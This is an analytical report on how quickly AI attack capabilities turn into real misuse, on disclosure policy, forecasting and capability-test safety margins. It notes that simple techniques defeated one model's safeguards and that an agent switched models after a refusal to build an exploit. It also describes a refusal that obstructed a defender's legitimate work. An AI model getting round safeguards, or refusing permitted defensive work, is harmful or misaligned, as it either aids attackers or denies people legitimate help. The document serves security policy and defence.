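Lack of demand is a better explanation. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues made this point in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), noting that someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Few people want to cause random crashes, and those who do have easier methods.

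Biology is a harder case to interpret. The MIT classroom exercise from June 2023 showed that a chatbot could suggest dangerous pathogens, and no publicly documented attack since then has depended on AI advice. The best evidence on whether AI could help is the laboratory trial with 153 novices described earlier, which Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

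Four people in the group with AI (about 5%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (7%) in the group with only the internet. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

With so few completions, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from AI. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI had more than tripled the completion rate. The participants were novices using mid-2025 models, so the trial is good evidence that those models did not make laboratory work easy for beginners, but weak evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

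The lack of reported misuse is more reassuring for road signs than for biology, because crash investigators would probably notice an altered sign, while a secret weapons project could go undetected for years.

### Why some cases moved faster

| First public demonstration | First documented misuse | Routine misuse | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents exploiting disclosed flaws, April 2024 | September 2025, about 30 targets | From about September 2026 | Good for 2026, with several independent observers; weaker for 2025, which depends on Anthropic |
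| AI agents exploiting undisclosed flaws, June 2024 | Reported in May 2026, possibly before use | None documented | Moderate: Google inferred the use of AI from the code |
| Voice cloning, November 2016 | March 2019, €220,000 stolen | By about March 2023 | Moderate: an insurer's account, then an official warning without a count |
| AI ransomware prototype (PromptLock), August 2025 | None linked to the prototype | None linked to the prototype | Good: the creators identified themselves |
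| Altered road signs, July 2017 | None known | None known | Fairly good: investigators would probably notice |
| AI advice on dangerous pathogens, June 2023 | None known | None known | Poor: secret work could go unnoticed |

Success rates in the original demonstrations don't distinguish the techniques that quickly became threats from those that didn't. A high success rate is little help in predicting misuse if nobody wants the result. Criminals adopted AI hacking but ignored road signs, even though the altered stop sign worked far more consistently than GPT-4, which succeeded 40% of the time.

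The clearest difference is that hacking and fraud were already profitable, so AI only had to make an existing crime cheaper. Someone planning to use altered road signs or pathogens would have had to start almost from nothing.

Quick feedback probably helped too. Dave Chismon of the NCSC, whose argument Martin summarises, thinks AI suits attackers because attacks have a clear measure of success, such as whether an exploit works. A fraudster also finds out quickly whether a victim has paid, while feedback in laboratory biology is much slower.

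In both hacking and voice cloning, a few capable groups acted first, and wider use followed once the tools were cheap and easy to obtain. In hacking, the first documented misuse came 17 months after the demonstration, and the marked rise described by the NCSC came about 12 months after that. For voice cloning, the corresponding intervals were 28 months and about four years. The appearance of ready-made tools may therefore be a better warning of routine misuse than the first reported attack.

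PaperCut came 28 months after Fang and colleagues' paper, and the first voice fraud came 28 months after Adobe's demonstration. The match is a coincidence. PaperCut was a mass campaign that followed at least a year of smaller misuse, while the voice fraud was a single theft.

With only six cases and several plausible explanations, it is easy to find an explanation that fits every case, so the pattern could be wrong. The next demonstration will be a better test of the pattern than the six cases it was drawn from.

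### How the choice of cases distorts the record

People remember demonstrations that led to crimes and forget most of the rest. Suppose researchers publish 100 demonstrations and five lead to misuse. A reviewer who remembers all five but only three of the other 95 will think that misuse followed 63% of demonstrations instead of 5%. The six cases in the table are also a skewed sample, chosen because they are well known or make a useful contrast, so the fraction that led to misuse can't serve as a base rate.

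The intervals also depend on the choice of start and end dates. Fang and colleagues had published work on agents that hacked simple practice websites before their April 2024 paper, and starting from that earlier work would lengthen every interval in the hacking case. The end date matters more, since the interval from April 2024 is 17 months to the espionage campaign, 25 to Google's report and 28 to PaperCut. Someone could therefore choose dates to argue that threats arrive quickly or slowly. Defining the starting event and the misuse before looking up any dates guards against this.

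Documented cases also overrepresent careless attackers. Unit 42 learned so much about the July campaign because the attacker's agent exposed its own files, and Google recognised AI's role in the zero-day exploit because the criminals left obvious signs in the code. More careful attackers may have started earlier without anyone noticing. If the reports are correct, misuse therefore began no later than the dates in the misuse columns.

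The order of events also doesn't prove that a demonstration caused the misuse. None of the reports shows that the PaperCut attacker had read Fang and colleagues' paper, and models were improving for everyone in the meantime. The 28 months measure how long a capability took to appear in a large criminal campaign after researchers first showed it, not how much the paper helped criminals.

A less biased study would select demonstrations by a fixed rule that ignores what happened next. For example, researchers could take every dangerous-capability result that the main AI developers and government institutes published in 2024 and search for misuse of each one, defining misuse the same way throughout. Most would probably have no known misuse. The researchers would record those as unfinished cases, with the observation period ending a few months before the search to allow for late reports. Even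 50 results selected this way would give a better estimate of the base rate than any number of famous examples.

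## Deciding what to publish about a demonstration

An evaluator who has seen a model do something dangerous has to decide whom to tell. Publishing the result warns defenders, but it may also show attackers that an idea works and lead to earlier misuse. The decision can therefore change the delay between demonstration and real-world threat that the evaluator is trying to estimate.

Security researchers have argued about the same choice for decades, and most favour one of three policies. Under *full disclosure*, whoever finds a software flaw publishes everything about it at once. Supporters say that attackers may already know about the flaw, that users can protect themselves only if they know too, and that embarrassment makes companies fix their software faster.

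Under *coordinated disclosure*, whoever finds a software flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and publishes it after a fixed period. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes the usual version, popularised by Google's Project Zero, in which the maker has up to 90 days to release a patch. The deadline stops the maker from ignoring the report indefinitely.

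Under *withholding*, the finder tells nobody, or only a few trusted people, because a flaw that no attacker knows about does no harm.

### Is it worth looking for flaws at all?

The case for withholding is stronger than it sounds. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, set it out in 2004 as a simple comparison. Suppose a researcher is the first person to find a flaw. If the researcher discloses it and the maker issues a patch, attackers will break into the computers of people who are slow to install the patch, at a cost of C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is a probability p that an attacker finds the flaw later. That attacker uses it secretly at first, at a cost of C_priv, and then it becomes public anyway. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if:

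p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, p has to be above 80%. Even if they would do equal damage, p has to be above 50%. Rescorla deliberately chose assumptions that favoured disclosure, including that every later finder would be an attacker.

Whether to publish a software flaw depends on how often two people find the same one. Rescorla reasoned that if researchers were using up a limited stock of flaws, they would find fewer over time in each release of a program. Records for releases such as Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1 did not clearly show this decline. The stock might be so large that rediscovery was rare, in which case publishing flaws could do more harm than good. Rescorla also found no good evidence that embarrassment makes companies improve their software.

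Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, replied in 2006 with seven and a half years of data on 15 versions of the operating system OpenBSD. They separated old code from new, because flaws in new code can hide an improvement in the old. Of the reported vulnerabilities, 62% were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these older flaws became less frequent over time, which suggests that fewer were left to find. Their number fell slowly, since they had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

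OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful about security, so other software might not improve in the same way. But Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, they report that both programs became less vulnerable with age.

These studies answer only part of Rescorla's objection. They are good evidence that finding and fixing flaws improves software, but they don't show that disclosing a particular flaw prevents more damage than it causes.

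AI probably strengthens the case for disclosure by making rediscovery more likely. The Decoder reports security researcher Himanshu Anand's argument that finders can no longer assume nobody else has spotted the same flaw. If many people run similar models over the same code and p, the chance of rediscovery, rises to 95%, disclosure is worthwhile whenever secret attacks would do more than about 5% as much damage as public ones.

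Rediscovery is even more likely for an AI capability than for a single flaw. If an evaluator keeps quiet about what a model can do, other people with the same model, or with next year's, will probably find out. But Rescorla's comparison also assumes that disclosure comes with a patch, and there may be no patch for an AI capability.

### How disclosure affects attacks

*Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), by Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, used records of attacks on decoy machines to compare secret flaws, published flaws without a patch and published flaws with one. When a software maker patched a flaw that had been secret, attacks rose sharply and then gradually declined, probably because the patch revealed the flaw to attackers. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, probably because attackers learned little from the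 patch and it mainly left them with fewer targets.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared full disclosure with more limited disclosure, using alerts from companies' intrusion detection systems. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws began sooner and reached more of the potential targets, but the total number of attacks was about the same. Full disclosure had a larger effect when researchers were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because defenders were too busy to respond to all of them. Disclosures are rising quickly in 2026, so the effect could be larger now than the one the paper measured.

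Both studies were observational, and people who find flaws may publish dangerous ones differently from minor ones. Still, the results suggest that disclosure mostly changes when attacks happen, which does serious harm if defenders need time to respond but little if they can act at once.

### When defenders have no patch

Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020 that publication is less useful where fixes are slow or impossible. They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. They also ask whether defenders can find an effective countermeasure and get it to everyone who needs it. Automatic updates make that easier for software.

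Publishing a demonstration shortens the time people are exposed to misuse only if it speeds up defenders more than attackers. Suppose that without publication, misuse would begin in month 12 and defenders would be ready in month 18, leaving people exposed for six months. Suppose also that publication would bring misuse forward to month 9. If defenders were then ready by month 10, people would be exposed for only one month. If the defence were hard to speed up and arrived in month 17, they would be exposed for eight months.

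The argument partly favours publication for AI hacking, because an evaluator can report the flaws a model has found and the software's makers can patch them. But the PaperCut campaign began four days after the emergency patches came out, so the patches helped only the organisations that installed them almost immediately.

Voice cloning fits Shevlane and Dafoe's argument less well. There is no patch for it, but a company that knows about voice-cloning fraud can require staff to call back before sending money. A public warning therefore helps with defence, and it doesn't have to include the cloning software. This makes their argument a better reason to withhold a method than to hide the fact that it works.

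In biology, attackers could use a published method at once, while a new vaccine or better screening of laboratory orders would take months or years. This is the strongest case for withholding the method.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI compromised with GPT-2 by releasing it in stages. In February 2019, it announced the text generator and published only the smallest version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. The two master's students published their copy in August, so OpenAI could not have kept a comparable model from the public for much more than six months.

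OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This doesn't show that the delay worked, because GPT-2 may never have been useful enough to misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study how convincing GPT-2's text was and to build programs that could detect it. It was useful practice, but it is poor evidence of how well a delay would work for a model that attackers badly want.

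### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it described the model's abilities publicly but limited access to a programme called Project Glasswing. Twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use the model to find flaws in their own and open-source software. More than 40 other organisations received access. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic expected other models to catch up and wanted to give defenders a head start.

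Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, measured what the defenders did with it. The study compares the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude from all its models. It covers the six months on either side of the launch. Relative to the Chinese firms, the 13 Glasswing members increased their disclosures by about 120%, or 36 a month each. They took no longer than before to fix flaws that outsiders had reported.

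Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they are smaller and follow stricter national rules on disclosure. Mosk also compared the members with 26 large firms from other countries. In that comparison, disclosures rose by only about 40%, but the data stop in May, before Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations.

Mosk found that the number of exploited flaws did not change, although the extra disclosures could have given attackers more to work with. Both before and after the launch, the members together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share of members' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, relative to Chinese firms, but this fall does not show that attacks decreased.

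Before the launch, the members disclosed about 380 flaws a month. If disclosures double while the number exploited stays at 6.5 a month, the exploited share falls from 1.7% to 0.9%, even though attackers are using as many flaws as before. The counts of exploited flaws are also too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction, though they do rule out a doubling.

Researchers published demonstrations, in the form of exploit code, for about two thirds more of the members' flaws than before, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. The number of flaws that attackers were seen exploiting did not rise, at least in the first few months.

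Mosk's results are good evidence that defenders can use early access productively, but much weaker evidence that restricting the model prevented attacks, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released it to everyone. By May, Glasswing members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them still undisclosed, compared with about 470 extra disclosures a month. Until the makers of the affected products fix these flaws, the members are relying on attackers not to find them.

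### Did open-weight models make the restriction pointless?

By June, Uren (2026) was arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that keeping dangerous models from criminals was an unwinnable battle. One example is an unsophisticated hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, neither of which was still among the best models. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations of their usage rules. Uren thought that the hacker could by then have done the same with an open-weight model, and that governments should concentrate on improving security instead of trying to keep such models from criminals.

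Uren was right about ordinary hacking, which never required Mythos Preview. But the restriction was meant to delay the spread of a rarer skill, building sophisticated exploits, and in June it was too early to call that delay pointless. Even in July, Kimi K3 could not achieve code execution on any of the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench.

The gap then narrowed quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. It held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners had access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived, and gave GLM-5.3 as their example. They also found that simple techniques defeated its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

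On this account, Glasswing gave its members a head start of four to five months. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. GLM-5.3 matched only closed models from early 2026 on Epoch AI's cyber index, which suggests that the head start was longer for some tasks.

Restricting a model also delays defenders without access to it. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders because both can use the same tools. Hugging Face hosts open models and benefits from their popularity, but the objection is fair because most of the world's software comes from organisations that were not in Glasswing.

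### How little information attackers now need

Restricting a model protects people only if attackers can't get the same result from public information and a weaker model. Ament, Edelman and Barry reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (October 2026) that this protection had weakened. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a fix before the update containing it reaches users. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version came out, and it produced a working exploit for all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

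GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preparation and early tests. The researchers spent a similar amount on Chrome without success.

Six successes out of six are less conclusive than they look because the attacks on the most recent versions were not independent tests. They all relied on the same additional flaw, which was not yet public. The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on 27 October. Epoch AI published the report two days later, in a small example of coordinated disclosure.

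Only a few months earlier, Anthropic had reported similar results as a frontier capability. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on published patches, the model built working exploits from 8 of 18 patches for Firefox and 8 of 21 for Windows, even though Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the slowest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours. GLM-5.3 needed only one working exploit for each version of Firefox, while Anthropic counted every patch separately, so GLM-5.3's perfect score doesn't show that it's the better model.

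Attackers may not even need a published fix. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a flaw in a web library for the programming language OCaml. Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the library, received a private report of the flaw in August and used an AI agent to look for it, knowing roughly what the problem was. Claude Fable refused the request because Madhavapeddy was not part of Glasswing, so the agent used DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agent found several related problems and produced a working exploit in under a minute. Claude Fable's safeguards obstructed a defender in this case, and an attacker could have avoided them by switching models in the same way.

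Madhavapeddy then posted a proposed fix publicly so other developers could review it. About ten minutes later, Madhavapeddy's own web server began receiving requests that tested for the same kind of flaw.

The agent's success shows that a vague description can be enough, although the evidence comes from one library and an expert who knew the code. The requests are weaker evidence. They were only attempts, and their timing could have been a coincidence, because automated programs constantly test websites for common flaws.

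### What this does to embargoes

An *embargo* is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. It works if nobody else finds the flaw, nothing leaks, and users can install the update before attackers work out what it fixes. AI makes all three conditions harder to meet.

Attackers can now do more with leaked details of a software flaw than they once could. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, reports that leaks broke two of the security company Calif's embargoes within about a month. In October, details of a flaw in the programming language PHP leaked, and PHP's developers had to rush out a release. In November, details of a Java flaw leaked. Calif announced the flaw early, on 17 November, and Java's developers issued fixes that afternoon.

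The time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it has also become more dangerous. Suppose a fix appears in public code seven days before users can get it. RAND reported in 2017 that professionals took a median of 22 days to write an exploit, which is too slow to attack during that week. A model that writes one in two days can leave every user exposed for the other five. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing updates faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but the researchers doubt this is fast enough.

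Smaller projects have more trouble speeding up. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). About three quarters of the reports contained something worth investigating. Getting a CVE number for a flaw used to take two or three days and now takes three or four weeks.

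Attackers' speed is therefore a reason to shorten the 90-day deadline, but maintainers have reason to ask for more time because reports are piling up. A shorter deadline helps only if someone can write and test the fix in time, so a finder who also supplies a good fix may do more for users than one who sets a stricter deadline.

Withholding details can still help for a few days, but long embargoes are becoming less useful. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) explains that Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. If a model can build an exploit from the fix alone, hiding the report does little to protect them.

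For an AI evaluator, the main danger is publishing specific hints. Attackers learn where to look if they read that a model found a serious flaw in the part of a particular browser that displays images, but they learn little they couldn't test for themselves if they read only that the model can find serious flaws in browsers. An evaluator who has found real flaws should leave out the product and the type of flaw until a fix has reached users.

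### How much detail to release

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table divides a demonstration into four levels of detail.

| Level of detail | Example | Who needs it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A model completed a simulated attack on a company | The public, governments, other developers and likely targets | It may draw attackers' attention |
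| Success rate | 3 of 10 attempts, with the cost of each | Forecasters and security teams deciding what to prepare for | It shows attackers whether the attack is worth trying |
| Conditions | Undefended network, no human help, safeguards off | Anyone judging whether the result applies to real targets | Details of tools or targets can become instructions |
| Full method | Prompts, code and complete records of the attempts | The model's developer, makers of affected software and a few independent checkers | Others can repeat the attack |

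Older evidence from software supports treating the full method as the main thing to withhold. Browne and colleagues, cited by Rescorla, found that break-ins were fairly rare when only a description of a flaw was public and rose dramatically once attackers had a tool to exploit it. Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that this difference is shrinking, because an AI agent can turn some descriptions into tools. But a description of a general capability gives an agent much less useful information than a description of a flaw in a named program.

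Evaluators should normally publish the success rate and the conditions together. "The model succeeded in every attempt" would have been an alarming summary of Zero Energy if it had left out that nobody was defending the network. AISI published the number of attempts, the cost, the computing budget and the state of the defences, enough for a forecaster to use the result. The exact prompts would add little to a forecast and could save an attacker weeks of work.

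Withholding the method makes a result harder to check. Rohlf could not check how the GPT-4 agent had succeeded, partly because Fang and colleagues had withheld their prompt. Security specialists complained that Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign also left out details they needed to check it. Publishing a warning achieves very little if defenders don't believe it, because they won't act on it.

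One solution is to let a few outsiders examine the full method and publish their conclusions. A government institute such as AISI or CAISI could repeat some of the attempts and report whether its success rate was similar. The checkers should be independent of the model's developer, which may want its product to look either powerful or safe.

Evaluators can also release more detail later. Calif published a technical account of the Java flaw after the fixes came out, but held back its exploits for particular applications. An evaluator could similarly announce a demonstration at once, with its success rate and conditions, and release the method after software makers have fixed the flaws and most users have installed the updates. For a capability with no fix, such as help with a biological weapon, it may never be safe to publish the method. The evaluator can still give it to the model's developer,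 who needs it to improve the safeguards.

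## Turning the estimate into a decision

Anyone preparing for a threat needs a target date and a rule for when to start. GPT-5.5's 3 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones are a good practice case, because any forecast based on them can now be checked against about seven months of later events.

### A forecast from three successes in ten

In the demonstration, GPT-5.5 attacked a network of around 20 machines. AISI estimates that the same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. The real-world equivalent would be a campaign in which AI agents take full control of the networks of at least ten organisations, without a person directing each step. The lag between the two is measured from April 2026, when GPT-5.5 came out.

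The time-horizon curve converts the success rate into a waiting time. If 50% horizons are five times as long as 80% horizons, a 30% success rate on a 20-hour attack implies a 50% horizon of about 7.5 hours. The horizon must then double 1.4 times for the success rate on that attack to reach 50%, and 3.7 times for it to reach 80%. This would take about 7 and 18 months, respectively, if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, or 11 and 30 months if it doubles every 8 months. The calculation makes the large assumption that one network is typical of all 20-hour attacks.

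The reliability attackers need depends on who they are. A gang that can pick weak companies and move on after a failure may find a 30% success rate good enough. A gang that pays for access to each network would want better odds, perhaps 50%. Real networks also have defenders, so the late case requires 80% in the undefended test as a rough allowance for the extra skill needed to get past them.

For access, published lags for open-weight models on cyber tasks range from four to ten months, with six near the middle. For adoption, an experienced gang might need less than a month, and one that has to build its own tools might need three. The late case uses 17 months, the time between the GPT-4 paper and the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected. That is probably too long, since part of that time was spent waiting for better models.

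The first open-weight model to match GPT-5.5 will also succeed about 30% of the time, so any further wait for reliability comes after the wait for access. Adoption can overlap with reliability, because a gang can build its tools around a mediocre model while better ones arrive. With r, a and d for reliability, access and adoption, the total wait is:

W = a + max(r, d)

| | Early | Middle | Late |
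|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate attackers need | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Doubling time | Not needed | 4.7 months | 8 months |
| Reliability (r) | 0 | 7 months | 30 months |
| Access (a) | 4 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| Adoption (d) | Under 1 month | 3 months | 17 months |
| Total wait (W) | Under 5 months | 13 months | 40 months |
| Date | September 2026 | May 2027 | August 2029 |

Adding all three delays would have given 16 months in the middle case and 57 in the late one.

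The dates still need probabilities, which are a matter of judgement. A reasonable set would be 20% by the end of September 2026, 50% by the end of May 2027 and 85% by the end of August 2029. The other 15% covers the chance that defenders keep up, or that attackers find easier ways to make money.

The middle date is very uncertain because it rests on only ten attempts. AISI's first published count for GPT-5.5 was 2 successes in 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Starting from that count instead of 3 in 10 would move the middle date from May to September 2027. The 95% interval for 3 in 10 is 11% to 60%, which gives dates from March 2028 (at 11%) to January 2027 (at 60%).

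### What had happened by December 2026

The event happened slightly before the early date. The PaperCut campaign began on 31 August, and its agents took full control of the networks of 12 organisations. The NCSC's "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks also dates from September.

A forecast of 20% by the end of September was therefore poor, though one event can't prove it unreasonable. The three probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.30, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would have scored by answering 50% to every question. All three questions depend on the same event, so they count as a single result.

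The forecast's reasoning was further off than its date. It assumed that attackers would wait for an open-weight model as good as GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 did complete The Last Ones in July, but the PaperCut attacker used a DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek V4-Pro had done worse on that test than much older closed models. The agents took full control of only 3% of the organisations they broke into, but with 395 victims that was enough. So the attacker needed neither the model access nor the reliability that the forecast had treated as necessary.

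The best restricted models also improved much faster than the projection. Starting from GPT-5.5, the faster doubling time implies 80% success on a network like The Last Ones in about October 2027. By 1 December 2026, AISI was reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the better-secured Zero Energy in every run. AISI had expected that test to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The result is evidence only about capability and, as Thesis9 points out, doesn't show that someone with the public version could break into a real company.

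The worked forecast benefits from hindsight, so it looks better than a real forecast made in May would have. The definition requires ten organisations, and PaperCut reached 12. If the definition had required 25, PaperCut wouldn't count, and the forecast would still be open. The four-month and ten-month access lags come from a report that AISI published in July. The early case also treats a 30% success rate as sufficient, which is easier to defend now that a campaign has succeeded with a rate of 3%. An evaluator in May might well have required 80%, which would have moved the middle date to April 2028.

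Nobody can remove these advantages in December, so the only real protection is to write down the forecast and its definitions before the events happen.

### Stating the forecast

A usable version of the middle estimate might read: "There is a 50% chance that, by 31 May 2027, a campaign will have begun in which AI agents take full control of the networks of at least ten organisations. A government agency or security company must confirm it by 31 August 2027." The extra three months allow for the delay before misuse becomes public.

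Each part of that sentence prevents a later argument. The number of organisations means a single odd case doesn't count. "Full control" excludes the much larger group of victims whose passwords the agents merely collected. Naming who must confirm the event rules out rumours and companies' advertising.

Words with fixed meanings can replace numbers. British intelligence assessments, including the NCSC's, use a yardstick in which "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35%, "highly likely" 80 to 90% and "almost certain" 95% or more. A reader who doesn't know the yardstick may take "unlikely" to mean something closer to 5%.

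The forecast should also list in advance what evidence would change it, and by how much. Suppose that in May the evaluator gives the forecast misuse a one-in-three chance of happening by the end of the year, which is odds of 1 to 2. The evaluator also judges that an open-weight model that can complete The Last Ones is three times as likely to appear by July if the misuse will happen this year as if it won't. When Kimi K3 completes the attack, the odds triple to 3 to 2, which is a probability of 60%.

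Other evidence would lower the estimate. If models that can successfully attack an undefended network fail repeatedly once AISI adds active defenders, the evaluator should allow more time for attacks to become reliable. A few months without reported misuse should count for less, because reports arrive late.

### Safety margins and retesting

A safety margin puts the level that triggers action below the level that is actually dangerous. The gap has to be wide enough to cover both the time until the next test and the time needed to respond. If capability doubles every D months, the smallest safe margin is:

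margin in doublings = (months between tests + months to respond) ÷ D

Suppose an evaluator considers an eight-hour time horizon dangerous, tests every three months and needs six months to put safeguards in place. Up to nine months could then pass between the horizon crossing the alarm threshold and the safeguards being ready. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, that is about 1.9 doublings, so the alarm should be set at a horizon of about two hours. If capability is growing twice as fast, it should be set at about 34 minutes.

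Testing more often narrows the margin, but in this example even continuous testing would leave a margin of 1.3 doublings to cover the six-month response. Capability also sometimes jumps by several doublings in one release, so a model can pass the alarm level and the dangerous level on the same day. A developer can deal with that by testing unfinished versions during training, but an outside evaluator who first sees the model shortly before release can't.

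Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, specified both a testing interval and a safety margin. It called for tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power. The alarm level was to be set a factor of six below the dangerous level. This margin was deliberately larger than the fourfold testing interval so that training could continue during the tests.

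Later versions loosened the schedule. The October 2024 policy required a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. It also called for informal staff forecasts of how much test results would rise before the next round. Version 3, in February 2026, introduced risk reports published every three to six months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, capability can more than double in six months.

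OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3 Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out. This works like a safety margin, but its size depends on how cautious the company's staff are at the time.

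Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the formula. Its first version, in May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training on a finished model. The 2025 versions use an "alert threshold" to flag models that may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the cyberattack alert threshold in 2025 without reaching the dangerous level, and Google said it had sped up its work on safeguards as a result.

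The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 and signed by all three companies, is unusual in requiring a forecast. Its safety chapter requires developers to define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. Developers can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts produced with other companies, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The code also requires a safety margin that allows for later improvements, weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments.

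The EU duty only requires a company to estimate when its own model will reach a tier. A rival's open-weight model may reach that tier first, and nobody has to estimate when attackers will start using either model. But if a company publishes a date, others can later check whether it was right, which most safety policies don't make possible.

### The lag between crossing a threshold and noticing it

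A threshold is useful only if tests reveal that an AI model has crossed it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how late that discovery might come.

They place danger on a single scale, here from 0 to 10, and assume that AI systems rise one point per time step. Each part of the scale has a test sensitivity k, which is higher where testers have more or better tests. Testers report the highest level of danger that any test has detected. There are no false alarms, so the reported level is never above the true one. If sensitivity is constant, the chance of still not having noticed a crossing once the true level is x points above the threshold is:

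e^(−kx)

In the main example, the threshold is 5. With a sensitivity of 2, testers notice the crossing after half a step on average. With a sensitivity of 0.5, they take about 1.5 steps, and there is an 8% chance that they haven't noticed by level 10. If a new model came out every three months and each was one step up, the average lag would be about six weeks at the higher sensitivity and four and a half months at the lower.

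The results get much worse if good testing stops soon after the threshold. Bova and colleagues cut the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, to represent testers running out of money for harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to about 9% for the better testers and 41% for the weaker ones. If the threshold itself lies where testing is already weak, both groups miss it more than 80% of the time.

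A lower threshold gives testers more chances to notice that a system has crossed it before the system becomes much more dangerous. But the tests also have to extend well above the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend spreading effort between the current frontier and much harder tests. AISI lacked hard enough tests in spring 2026 and acknowledged that its short cyber tasks could not show where the newest models' reliability would drop.

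The numbers are illustrative and not based on data from any real set of tests. A single scale may also fail to capture danger, since Kimi K3 could complete a network attack while failing at every browser exploit. The formula also treats tests at different levels as independent. If one bad prompt spoils all of them, testers can miss a crossing far more often than the formula predicts.

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) bases its simulation on real trends instead. The simulation runs from 2025 to 2030, with a time horizon that doubles every seven months, as METR had estimated. In METR's data, a task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to test. A thorough evaluation needs tasks ranging from those the model almost always solves to those it almost never does, so it gets more expensive as the time horizon grows. When money runs short, the simulated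 testers drop the hardest tasks first.

Bova compared two ways of detecting when a model reaches a two-week time horizon on these reduced budgets. A weighted score, which gives more credit for harder tasks and resembles the way many developers judge risk, detected the crossing late unless the budget was nearly complete. With small budgets, it often never detected the crossing at all. METR's method, which fits a curve to successes and failures, showed no such lag even on tight budgets.

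The comparison favours METR's method, because the simulated models' success rates follow the same kind of curve that the method fits. Real models' success rates follow it less closely, and a few failures on easy tasks were enough to distort METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is still a good reason to record each task's difficulty, because otherwise a drop in a test's average difficulty can hide a rise in capability.

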